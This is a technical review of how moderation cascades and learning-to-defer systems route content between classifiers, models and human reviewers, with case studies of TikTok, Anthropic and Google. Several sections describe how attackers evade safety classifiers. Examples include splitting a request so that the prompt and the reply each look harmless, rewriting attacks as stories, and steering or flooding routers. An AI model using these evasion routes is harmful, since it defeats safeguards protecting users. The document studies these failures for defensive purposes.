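A second opinion is useful only if it can change the decision. On the hypothetical platform, a review with a fee of 0.50 is worthwhile when the chance of harm lies between 7.2% and 76.7%, and this applies to a second review as well. After one reviewer answers, Bayes' rule gives a new chance of harm. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the best policy depends on the chance of harm before the first review:

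| Chance of harm before the first review | When to ask a second reviewer |
|---|---|
| 7.2% to 15% | If the first answers "harmful" |
| 15% to 60% | Never |
| 60% to 76.7% | If the first answers "harmless" |

A second review is therefore worth getting when the first contradicts fairly strong earlier evidence. For posts in the middle range, one review changes the probability enough to decide the case.

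Asking reviewers one after another is also cheaper than asking them together. Consider a coded post with a 10% chance of being harmful.

| Policy | Fees | Expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow without review | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One reviewer | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| A second only after "harmful" | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Both at once | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Asking both at once doesn't reduce errors further, because the platform should allow this post whenever the two disagree. It avoids a second wait, which can matter for content that spreads quickly. But it takes up two places in the queue for every post, so other posts wait longer.

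The small saving from a second opinion depends on the two reviewers making independent errors. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the total rises from 0.68 to about 0.74, slightly more than the total for a single review. The crowd workers' labels suggest that such overlap is common. If ten workers were each right 77% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 96% of the time, but the actual vote was right on 87% of the tweets. Either many workers misread the same tweets or some of the labels used as correct answers were wrong.

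Choosing reviewers by individual accuracy can increase the overlap in their errors, since the top two may have the same background and blind spots. A somewhat less accurate reviewer who knows a different dialect can be the better second choice. To find such pairs, the platform needs to know how often two reviewers err on the same post, which requires posts that both have labelled.

Combining a reviewer's answer with the classifier's adds a second opinion with little extra work, because the classifier has already run. Zhang and colleagues compared their full system with versions that could only defer or only combine. On two image datasets, the full system's average accuracy across coverage levels was about one percentage point higher than either restricted version's. On one of these datasets, where the human experts were 84% to 86% accurate, deferring worked better than combining when the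 classifier decided more than 60% of cases alone.

### The records each method needs

The methods differ in how much a platform has to know about its individual reviewers.

| Method | Records about reviewers | Records about posts |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and Weng | Average review speed for each type of post, but nothing about individuals | Type, lifetime and the cost found by the reviewer |
| Keswani and colleagues, 2021 | Each person's past answers, with gaps allowed | Trusted labels, plus dialect for the fairness versions |
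| Keswani and colleagues, 2022 | Each person's answers and some sign of which posts suit them | Dialect or another grouping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each person's answer to every training example | A consensus label computed from the answers and the classifier |

Public datasets seldom support this work. Keswani and colleagues point out that these datasets often include only a combined label, such as the majority vote, which doesn't show who gave which answer. To help fix this, they planned to publish their crowd workers' individual answers under pseudonyms. None of the four papers tests its method on records from a working moderation team.

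A platform's own records also show only how each reviewer did on the posts assigned to them. If the deferral rule always sends coded posts to reviewer A, the platform never learns whether reviewer B has become good at them. It can avoid this by assigning a small share of posts to reviewers at random and having a second person independently label some of those posts.

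## What deployed moderation cascades save and what they miss

The cascades that companies describe publicly use simpler deferral rules than those in most research so far. A lightweight filter clears almost everything, and a more compute-intensive model checks the rest. TikTok, Anthropic and Google have published enough figures to show how much this saves, but much less information about the harm their systems miss.

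### Similarity to known violations at TikTok

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade for newly uploaded videos. The first stage compares each upload with "seed" videos that represent known high-risk content. It turns the upload into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar videos close together, and passes the upload to the next stage if its embedding is close enough to a seed's. Annotators choose some seeds, and a clustering algorithm picks others. The filter needs no labelled training data, and TikTok can adapt it quickly by changing the seeds.

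The second stage is a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a video breaks a rule. The system converts the model's scores for the two answers into a probability and compares it with a threshold.

The filter clears 97.5% of videos, so the model runs on the other 2.5%. Wang and colleagues put the total compute at 1.5% of what running the model on every video would take. If every video needed the same compute, the total couldn't be below 2.5%, and they don't explain the difference.

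TikTok tested the cascade on live traffic for 12 types of violation. Automatic moderation actions rose by 41% on average, with increases between 22% and 66%. Precision, the share of actions that were correct, rose by 19%. Multiplying the two averages gives about 68% more correct actions, or more than that if the 19% means percentage points. Wrongful actions may have risen or fallen. If the 19% is a relative increase, they fell only if more than about 60% of the old system's actions were correct, and Wang and colleagues don't report that share.

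Wang and colleagues also compared the multimodal model with an older type of video classifier on 50,000 labelled videos. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.61 for the new model and 0.37 for the old one. These scores measure only the second stage, because the videos were a random sample of those the filter had sent to it and so included no violations that the filter had cleared. The researchers call the filter's recall high without giving a figure, and they acknowledge a risk of missed violations.

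The same scores imply that at most 19% of the videos the filter passed on broke a rule. If π is that share, flagging every video would give an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). A model's best F1 can't be lower than this, because any model can flag everything if its threshold is set low enough, and the weakest model in the test had a best F1 of 0.313. Such low precision is acceptable for a first stage that only passes videos on, but a more precise filter could save more compute.

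The filter could miss many violations even if they are rare among cleared videos. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads. This implies about 380 million uploads a day. If the filter handled all of them, it would clear about 370 million. If one in every 10,000 cleared videos contained a violation, the filter would miss about 37,000 a day.

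### Probes on Claude's own activations

Anthropic's cascade screens conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive versions of it. The first used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and attackers got past it by making each look harmless on its own. The second used one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, which made such attacks harder but used 50% more compute.

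The third version put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The small classifier still had to run on everything, using about a third as much compute per input as the larger one, so it accounted for 77% of the total compute. In the latest version, a linear probe replaces it. Like Google's probe, it works on the chatbot's own hidden states, or activations, which it multiplies by learned weights. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

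The probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it, but each training label applies to the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens and weight the loss at each token by

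wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can rate the opening as harmless even in a conversation that ends badly. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the reply.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the conversation. The final score is

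0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage keeps what the first one found. In tests on past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

The table compares the four versions, with compute relative to the oldest version and refusals as a share of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each version, and the last two columns give the number of attempts and of serious successes. An attack counted as a serious success if, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, it drew at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

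| Version | Compute | Refused | Attack attempts | Serious successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The latest version uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the cascade. A newer, more efficient classifier had already cut compute to a third, or about 50 on the table's scale. Placing a probe in front of it then cut compute to 3.5, a further factor of 14.

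In a month-long shadow deployment on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe passed on. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%. The latest version also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

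Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused requests were harmful, so the 0.05% refusal rate is only an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system wrongly refuses. That is at most 500 harmless requests per million. Biologists and chemists may send a disproportionate share of these, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

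Unlike TikTok's test, the attack campaign covered the whole cascade, so a harmful conversation that the probe missed counted against the system. One serious success is too few for a reliable comparison with the previous cascade. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one success almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns. The results show that the latest version, which uses much less compute, resisted the attacks well, but not that it is more secure than its predecessor.

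Tests with paid attackers also don't measure how much harmful material gets through in ordinary use. The probe alone clears 94.5% of traffic, and no one has published an estimate of how many of those conversations were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that errors in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked, so tests of the classifiers alone would miss some failures.

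OpenAI uses a different first stage. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's description of a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. A topic filter passes on ordinary biology homework as well as dangerous requests, so the second stage has more harmless material to sort through, but the first stage only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than judging intent.

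### The Gemini probe and its second opinion

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested on cyberattack requests, about 8% of prompts fell between the probe's two thresholds and went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If all prompts were equally long, the cascade would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on every prompt. Their estimate that it costs one fiftieth as much may refer to a different setting or reflect shorter prompts between the thresholds.

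The separate error rates show why the two models complement each other.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
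| Known jailbreak methods, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash is better at recognising attacks that unfold over a conversation or are hidden in a story, while the probe is better at recognising known evasion methods and at not flagging ordinary security questions. A cascade can combine these strengths only if the probe is uncertain about the prompts that Flash classifies better. If the probe confidently classifies an attack hidden in a story as safe, the cascade doesn't send it to Flash.

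The probe's design also strongly affects what it misses. The simplest version averages its score over every token, so a short attack request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly changes the result. This version missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any window of ten tokens, which reduced the misses to 3% without any long prompts in its training data. A different probe trained on long prompts had a similar overall error, but training it cost 22 times as much.

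Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They measured error rates on labelled test sets that combine some sampled user traffic with many synthetic prompts. A false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 flags per million harmless coding prompts. That may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a further check, but it would be a serious problem if each flag blocked a user. The 0.7% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the two rates cover different subjects, prompts and stages of the system.

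### One verdict for many advertisements

An older Google system saved even more by reviewing only a small share of near-identical items. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) applied it to 400 million ad images collected over 30 days, testing a policy that restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content.

The system first selects images that are likely violations because they resemble known violations, come from accounts with a history of violations or receive high scores from older models. It then removes duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have labels, and picks a varied sample of the rest. A large language model reviews about 400,000 images, or 0.1% of the total. The system copies each verdict to stored and incoming images that are nearly identical. All the labelled images then help select candidates for the next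 round.

Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped to remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads received under this policy. Qiao and colleagues describe this as twice the older model's recall, but they don't give the recall itself, and it can't be worked out from the 15% figure because other systems may have caught some of the remaining violations.

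Sharing one verdict across a group of ads reduces the number of reviews without necessarily increasing the expected number of errors. Suppose a platform has 1,000 ads in 100 groups of ten, all ads in a group deserve the same label, and the model is wrong 5% of the time. Reviewing every ad produces about 50 errors. Reviewing one ad per group produces about five wrong verdicts, each copied to ten ads, so the total is again about 50. But the errors are now clustered, so a single mistake can take down an advertiser's whole campaign. If a group also contains ads that deserve different labels, copying adds further errors. And because labelled images guide the next round of selection, a wrong label can cause more harmless images of the same kind to be sent to the model.

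Later systems also reserve the large model for a small share of the traffic. TikTok's filter also first selects videos by their similarity to known violations, but its model then judges each selected video separately. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose lead author works at Google, reports that running a large model on every post is often still too slow and expensive. Platforms typically use such models for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complex harassment, where smaller models fail. Qiao and colleagues were already extending their system to video, text and the pages that ads link to.

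### Where people enter the process

In the cascades of the earlier sections, a human reviewer decides the cases that are hardest for the models. Most removals on large platforms don't follow this pattern. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

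The other 5.9% amounts to about 6 million removals. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, so each averaged about nine removals a day. Their workload is larger than that, since they also review posts they leave up. The 94.1% covers only removals, so it can't show how many of the harder decisions people made or how often a model cleared a post without human review.

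Platforms have more time to review ads before publication. Meta says it holds every ad for 24 hours while automated systems and human reviewers check the ad and the pages it links to for violations. The hold avoids the problem in Lykouris and Weng's model, where a harmful post does damage while it waits for review. To evaluate Meta's deferral rule, an outsider would also need to know what share of ads reaches a person and how many errors each stage makes.

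Human review may also be slower elsewhere. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation data published under the DSA, found that automated moderation was associated with faster enforcement, while manual moderation was often associated with longer delays and decisions that applied only in certain countries. Platforms may give human reviewers the cases that take longest to resolve, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers cause the delays.

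Many automatic removals reach a human reviewer only if the user appeals. The user's choice then serves as the deferral rule, so reviewers label only the removals that users contest. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30. The true error rate would be 3% if all the unappealed removals were correct, and 30% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

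Published figures use different denominators. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. TikTok restored about 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8% (TikTok cites fewer than 5%). Those reversals were 0.024% of all uploads. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* also measures against all content, reporting that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content produced. For a platform that removes 0.5% of its content, wrongly removing 0.1% would mean that one removal in five was wrong.

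Changing how errors are defined can also make a system look better. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 put the error rate of automated moderation at about 6%, based on videos and ads reinstated after an appeal. The report for the following three months counted overturned enforcement decisions instead, and the rate was 1.4%. The systems may have improved, but comparing these two figures can't show whether they did. Social Media Today quoted TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct.

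All these rates concern posts that a platform acted against. If nobody removes a harmful post, there is no removal to appeal, so evidence of misses has to come from people who report it. One outside source is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it also accepts disputes about potentially violating content that platforms have left up.

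Courthouse News reported that the centre reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove alleged hate speech, and overturned 70% of the refusals. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. These cases show that harmful posts can stay up even after users report them, a type of error that the platforms' own accuracy figures leave out. The 70% is not a miss rate, because people who take a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most. Differences between platforms may also reflect which disputes users bring.

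### Whether learning the rule would pay

The table compares the four cascades of models.

| System | Who decides | Passed on | Reported saving | Deferral rule | Errors not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: TikTok videos | Similarity filter, then a multimodal model | 2.5% | Compute at 1.5% of full deployment | Chosen seeds and a similarity cut-off | Violations among cleared videos |
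| Cunningham and colleagues: Claude conversations | Probe, then probe and classifier together | 5.5% | Compute at 3.5% of the oldest version | Threshold on the probe's score | Misses in ordinary traffic, share of refusals that are false |
| Kramár and colleagues: prompts to Gemini | Probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 8% | About one fiftieth of Flash's cost | Two thresholds on the probe's score, tuned on labelled data | Errors of the deployed system |
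| Qiao and colleagues: Google image ads | Hand-written selection rules, then a language model | About 0.1% | Over 1,000 times fewer model reviews | Hand-set rules and cut-offs | Violations never selected, errors copied between ads |

SafeRoute tries to predict where the second stage would make a better decision, but none of the four trains its deferral rule to do this. The two probes learn to predict harm, and their developers then choose thresholds on that prediction. The Gemini cascade comes closest to a learned rule because its thresholds minimise a measured error, but it still treats prompts with the same score the same way.

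The error rates for Gemini suggest that a learned rule might help there. Compared with the probe, Flash misses half as many attacks written as stories but more than three times as many known jailbreaks. If the probe's activations show which kind of prompt it has received, a learned rule could send the stories to Flash and leave the jailbreaks to the probe, even when their scores are equal. The advantage would be smaller for Anthropic's cascade, which combines the scores from both stages and so still uses the probe's score after passing a conversation on.

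A fair test would compare a learned rule with the best available threshold at the same escalation rate. The two rules can lead to different outcomes only on inputs that one escalates and the other clears, so the test wouldn't need to measure every miss. If the first stage can't block anything itself, the outcome is also the same whenever the second stage allows the input. Reviewers then only need to check inputs that one rule escalates, the other clears and the second stage blocks.

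Suppose two rules each escalate 50,000 of a million posts, with 40,000 in common. The platform runs the second stage on the 20,000 posts that only one rule escalates, 10,000 from each.

| | Only the learned rule escalates | Only the threshold escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful posts caught | 300 | 120 |
| Harmless posts blocked | 200 | 130 |

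Per million posts, the learned rule catches 180 more harmful posts and wrongly blocks 70 more harmless ones. At the hypothetical platform's prices, the extra catches save 1,800 and the extra wrongful blocks cost 280, a net gain of 1,520. Reviewing the 750 blocked posts costs 375. The platform could compare the gain with the cost of building and maintaining the learned rule.

To train the rule, a platform would also have to run the second stage on a small random share of the traffic that the first stage clears. In Anthropic's cascade, adding 1% of the cleared conversations would raise the share that the second-stage classifier examines from 5.5% to about 6.4%. If reviewers also labelled some of the sampled conversations, the platform could estimate how much harm the first stage misses.

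A learned rule also has to be updated when the models change. Anthropic replaced both stages of its cascade within the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues describe. After such a change, a threshold only needs to be recalibrated, but a rule trained on the old second stage's mistakes needs examples of the new stage's mistakes. A gain measured once would therefore have to be large enough to justify retraining the rule each time the platform replaces a model.

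## Attackers, unfamiliar content and new reviewers

A platform knows when it replaces a model, but it may not notice when users change what they post or when reviewers change how they judge it. The consistency theorems assume that both stay the same, but people reword content that the filter removes, and new reviewers replace old ones. A new policy also changes the correct labels, so a reviewer who was right to allow a phrase last year may be wrong to allow it now.

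Deliberate changes in content do more damage than accidental ones. If a deferral rule makes a bad choice on one post in 1,000, its error rate stays near 0.1% as long as new posts resemble the old ones. But someone who finds one of the badly handled posts can send variations of it repeatedly, and the rule may fail on nearly all of them. A low average loss on last year's traffic offers little protection against this, because the average weights each weakness by how often ordinary users ran into it.

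### Misdirected cases and flooded queues

An attacker can exploit how a system chooses a decision-maker, as well as the labels it assigns. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, distinguish the harm of sending cases to a less reliable decision-maker from the harm of overloading a particular one.

On the hypothetical platform, the reviewer misses 5% of harmful posts in coded language, so reviewing one has an expected cost of 1.00, including the fee. The large model misses half of them, at an expected cost of 5.05 per post. Moving such a post from the reviewer to the large model therefore multiplies the expected cost by about five, even if neither miss rate changes.

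Flooding fills the reviewers' queue with posts that aren't worth reviewing. Reviewers lose time on these posts even if they judge every one correctly. At three minutes each, 100 such posts occupy one reviewer for five hours. If a plain post with a 20% chance of harm waits behind them, the delay adds 1.00 to the expected loss.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm limits the backlog by making it harder for a post to enter review when more posts of the same type are waiting. A flood of harmless posts that resemble coded ones could therefore keep real coded posts out of review, leaving them with a weaker decision-maker. Limiting the number of reviews that one account can trigger would reduce this risk.

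### Training against the worst small change

The defence that Montreuil and colleagues propose, called SARD, trains the router and leaves all the other models frozen. It starts from an equivalent way to write the deferral loss. Number the decision-makers from 0 to J, with the classifier as 0, and let C be the sum of all their costs on a training post. The cost of the router's choice r(x) is then

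Σⱼ (C − cⱼ) × [r(x) ≠ j] − (J − 1) × C

The robust loss replaces each bracket with its worst case:

Σⱼ (C − cⱼ) × max over x′ of [r(x′) ≠ j] − (J − 1) × C

Here x′ ranges over all inputs within a distance γ of x, measured by a p-norm, such as the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose a small guard wrongly allows a harmful post, which carries a penalty of 10, and a large guard blocks it, but using the large guard carries a penalty of 0.05. If the router picks the large guard for every permitted version of the post, the robust loss is 0.05. If some versions go to the small guard instead, the loss is 10.05. Training therefore favours a router that picks the large guard by a margin wide enough that small changes to the post don't alter the choice.

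The loss is pessimistic because it takes the worst version separately for each decision-maker. Once permitted changes can produce two different choices, every bracket equals 1 and the loss equals C. For example, the platform might add a reviewer who would also block the post, for a fee of 0.50. If small changes can only switch the router between the large guard and the reviewer, the platform pays at most 0.50. The robust loss is still 10.55 because it includes the error of the small guard, which the attacker can't make the router choose.

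This loss is also discontinuous, so SARD minimises a smooth version. For each decision-maker, it adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss. The penalty is proportional to the largest shift that a permitted change can cause in the gaps between the router's scores. A larger penalty keeps the scores steadier but may make the router less sensitive to real differences between posts.

For a related surrogate based on margins, Montreuil and colleagues prove that, when the minimizability gaps are zero and the loss is logarithmic,

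excess robust deferral loss ≤ classifier's excess loss + log 2 × router's excess surrogate loss

The margin-based surrogate is hard to minimise. The bound for SARD's smooth loss compares that loss with the lowest value of the margin-based surrogate, which can be lower than any value the smooth loss reaches. The bound may therefore stay above zero even after perfect training.

The guarantee covers only changes of size γ or less in the numbers that represent the input. It suits small changes to an image better than rewritten text, since a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the experts give the same answers to the altered input as to the original, so the guarantee doesn't cover an alteration that misleads both the router and the large model.

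SARD was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with three simulated experts, one of which could recognize only a few classes. The table compares SARD's accuracy with that of Mao and colleagues' 2023 two-stage loss.

| Router | No attack | General attack | Steered to expert 1 | Steered to expert 2 | Steered to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 loss | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
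| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

SARD's robust training lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacked. If all errors are equally bad, SARD is worth using only if attacks make up more than about 15% of traffic for the general attack, or 10% for the attack that steers inputs to the weak expert. These thresholds fall to about 7% and 4% if every error caused by an attack is a miss, every additional error on ordinary traffic is a wrongful block, and a miss is given a weight of 10 and a wrongful block a weight of 4.

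Robustness came with a smaller loss of performance in two other tests. In predicting house prices, both routers had an error of 0.17 without an attack. Steering cases to the weakest expert raised the error to 0.41 for the ordinary router and 0.18 for SARD. In object detection, the ordinary router scored 44.4 without an attack and 9.7 under the general attack, while SARD scored 43.9 and 39.0. None of these tests used text.

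In a jointly trained system, a small change to the input can alter both the predicted label and the choice of expert. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, extend the robust loss to this case by finding a separate worst version of the input for each label and each expert, which makes four on the hypothetical platform with its two labels and two experts. They prove H-consistency for the resulting classification loss, which is an upper bound on the damage any single permitted change can do. In tests on images and tabular data, they report much better robustness and competitive accuracy on unaltered inputs, though the method is still restricted to small changes.

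### Screening inputs before the router

A platform can also check inputs before they reach its router, without changing the router itself. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for routers that choose which language model answers a query. Attackers may try to make such a router run up costs, give other users worse answers, or pass a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards.

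The detector learns to tell whether two queries belong to the same category, normal or manipulated. It then compares each new query with several known normal ones and takes a majority vote. On average across four benchmarks, it detected more than 99% of manipulated queries and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal ones.

These detection results are for existing attack methods, and an attacker who knows about the detector might find a way around it. Even a small false alarm rate matters when manipulation is rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts were manipulated, a detector with a 2.5% false alarm rate would flag about 990 of them and about 25,000 normal ones. Blocking every flagged prompt would mostly affect ordinary users. At the prices in the earlier cascade example, checking the flagged prompts would cost about $260 with the large model and about $13,000 with human reviewers. Sending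 them to reviewers would also create the overload that the platform wanted to prevent.

### When the classifier and the deferral rule fail together

New slang or a new topic can also defeat a filter, even when nobody is trying to evade it. The deferral rule should then pass the content on, but it may depend on the same features as the classifier. SafeRoute's router, for example, takes the small guard model's last hidden state as input. If a new slur and an innocent phrase produce the same features, any rule that uses only those features must treat them alike. The classifier labels the slur harmless, and the deferral rule accepts the label because the classifier was reliable on the innocent phrase.

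Suppose the classifier misses 40% of a new kind of harmful post. If the deferral rule sent nine out of ten of those misses to later stages, and those stages caught them all, 4% of the harmful posts would get through. If the deferral rule missed the same posts as the classifier because they relied on the same features, the full 40% would get through. SafeRoute and RouteGuard scored lower on some unfamiliar sources, but those results don't show how much of the loss came from shared features. User reports can reveal such failures, but only after people have seen the posts.

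### Random audits of cleared posts

In a random audit, the platform draws posts at random from those the first stage cleared and has people label them. The draw doesn't depend on the classifier's features, and an attacker can't influence it by rewording a post. The audit also provides labels for posts that selective labels leave out.

If 0.1% of cleared posts are harmful, the chance that n audits include at least one of them is

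1 − 0.999ⁿ

If 0.1% of cleared posts are harmful, the chance that a random audit includes at least one of them reaches 95% at 2,995 posts and 99% at 4,603. If reviewers make no mistakes and find no harmful post among 2,995, the platform can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate among cleared posts is below 0.1%. At $0.50 each, those 2,995 audits cost about $1,500, slightly more than half the total cost of the million-post cascade.

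Measuring the miss rate takes many more audits than finding one miss. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points requires about 15,400 audits. In the cascade example, about one cleared post in 1,950 was harmful initially, so 2,995 audits would include at least one miss 78% of the time even if nothing had changed. It would take about 20,000 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had roughly doubled to 0.1%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

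Reviewers' mistakes can distort the count of harmful posts. Among 3,000 cleared posts, of which three are harmful, a reviewer with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags about 150. If reviewers err independently, a second check of the flagged posts leaves seven or eight false alarms on average, and a third leaves fewer than one. The two extra checks add only about 160 reviews. But if reviewers don't recognise a new slur either, more checks won't reveal it.

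Random audits are much better at finding widespread failures than small ones. If a campaign makes up one in 100,000 cleared posts, the platform needs about 300,000 audits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The platform can sample unusual posts more heavily to find such campaigns sooner, provided it records each post's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

### Learning a new reviewer from a few decisions

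Standard training ties a deferral rule to the people whose answers it learned from. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, introduced a method that can defer to someone whose decisions were absent from the training data. They assume that each reviewer E is a random draw from one unchanging population. The rule uses the post x and a description of the reviewer on duty, and the Bayes-optimal version defers if

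P(E is right about x) ≥ P(most likely label for x)

The description can come from a context set, a few cases for which the platform has both the reviewer's answer and the correct label. One version of the method adjusts a model of a typical reviewer to fit the context set. Another converts the set into a numerical summary and can give more weight to examples that resemble the current post.

Training uses Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss, summed over the reviewers who labelled each post, but the score for deferring also depends on the reviewer's description. Tailor and colleagues prove that this loss and a one-vs-all version are consistent. Each training post can have a different group of reviewers, which suits moderation records, where only a few people label each post.

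Suppose half of all reviewers know some new slang and judge it correctly 95% of the time, while the rest guess. The classifier is right 80% of the time. The average reviewer is right 72.5% of the time, so a rule based on the average never defers. A rule that can tell the two groups apart defers only to the reviewers who know the slang and leaves the other cases to the classifier, so the system is right 87.5% of the time.

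A context set with five slang posts can be enough to distinguish reviewers who know the slang from those who don't. A reviewer who judges all five correctly has a 96% chance of knowing the slang, so the system should defer. If the reviewer judges only four correctly, the chance is 57%, and the classifier is still the better choice. But if only 2% of posts contain the slang, a random context set of 50 posts includes one on average. Smaller differences between reviewers take far more examples to detect, as the crowd workers' labels showed.

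Tailor and colleagues tested the method on general images, traffic signs and skin lesions, and report that it performs well even as experts vary more. The assumption of a fixed population may not hold if a platform moves its reviews to a contractor in another country, whose reviewers may differ from everyone in the training data. The platform would then need training data from some of the new reviewers as well as a context set for each one.

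### Adapting while experts come and go

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps learning during use. For each post, it receives a list of the available experts, then either labels the post itself or defers to one of them. Its only feedback is whether that choice was correct and, if it deferred, the cost of the expert it chose.

The system usually takes the option with the highest linear score, but with probability γ it picks an available option at random. It then divides the result by the probability of choosing that option, so that rarely tried options get the right weight on average, and updates the scores with one gradient step.

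After T posts, the expected total deferral loss exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3), so halving the bound on the average excess per post takes eight times as many posts. The result assumes that the best single linear rule does as well on the surrogate loss as a separate linear rule for each post would. If reviewers' skills drift, a single rule can meet this condition only if the input includes something that tracks the drift, such as the date.

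The posts and the available experts can change in any way over time, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the system makes its random choices. The bound therefore doesn't cover people who see what the filter removes and reword their posts in response.

Duy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, √T, when one option accounts for almost all of the combined score. The label probabilities contribute 1 to that score in total, and each available expert adds 1 minus its expected cost, so no expert can account for more than half. The condition therefore holds only when one label is nearly certain and every available expert is almost useless or too expensive, which makes the faster rate of little use for deciding when to defer.

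The algorithm has two practical problems in moderation. With the published schedule for γ, it makes about 15,000 random choices in the first million posts. If it always had the hypothetical platform's four options, it would randomly allow about 3,750 posts and block about 3,750 others. It also needs feedback on whether each label it assigned was correct, but a platform doesn't find this out for a post it allows unless someone checks. Random audits could provide this feedback for a small share of posts, but learning would be slower.

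One experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories. The experts' knowledge and availability changed over time. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose. These runs used a variant of the algorithm that the theorems don't cover.

Another experiment used people's labels for images, with added noise that reduced each expert's accuracy to about 44%. The system was 65.2% accurate, compared with 61.5% for a rule that picked a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. The experts' skills and availability stayed fixed, so this comparison didn't test adaptation to new or changing reviewers.

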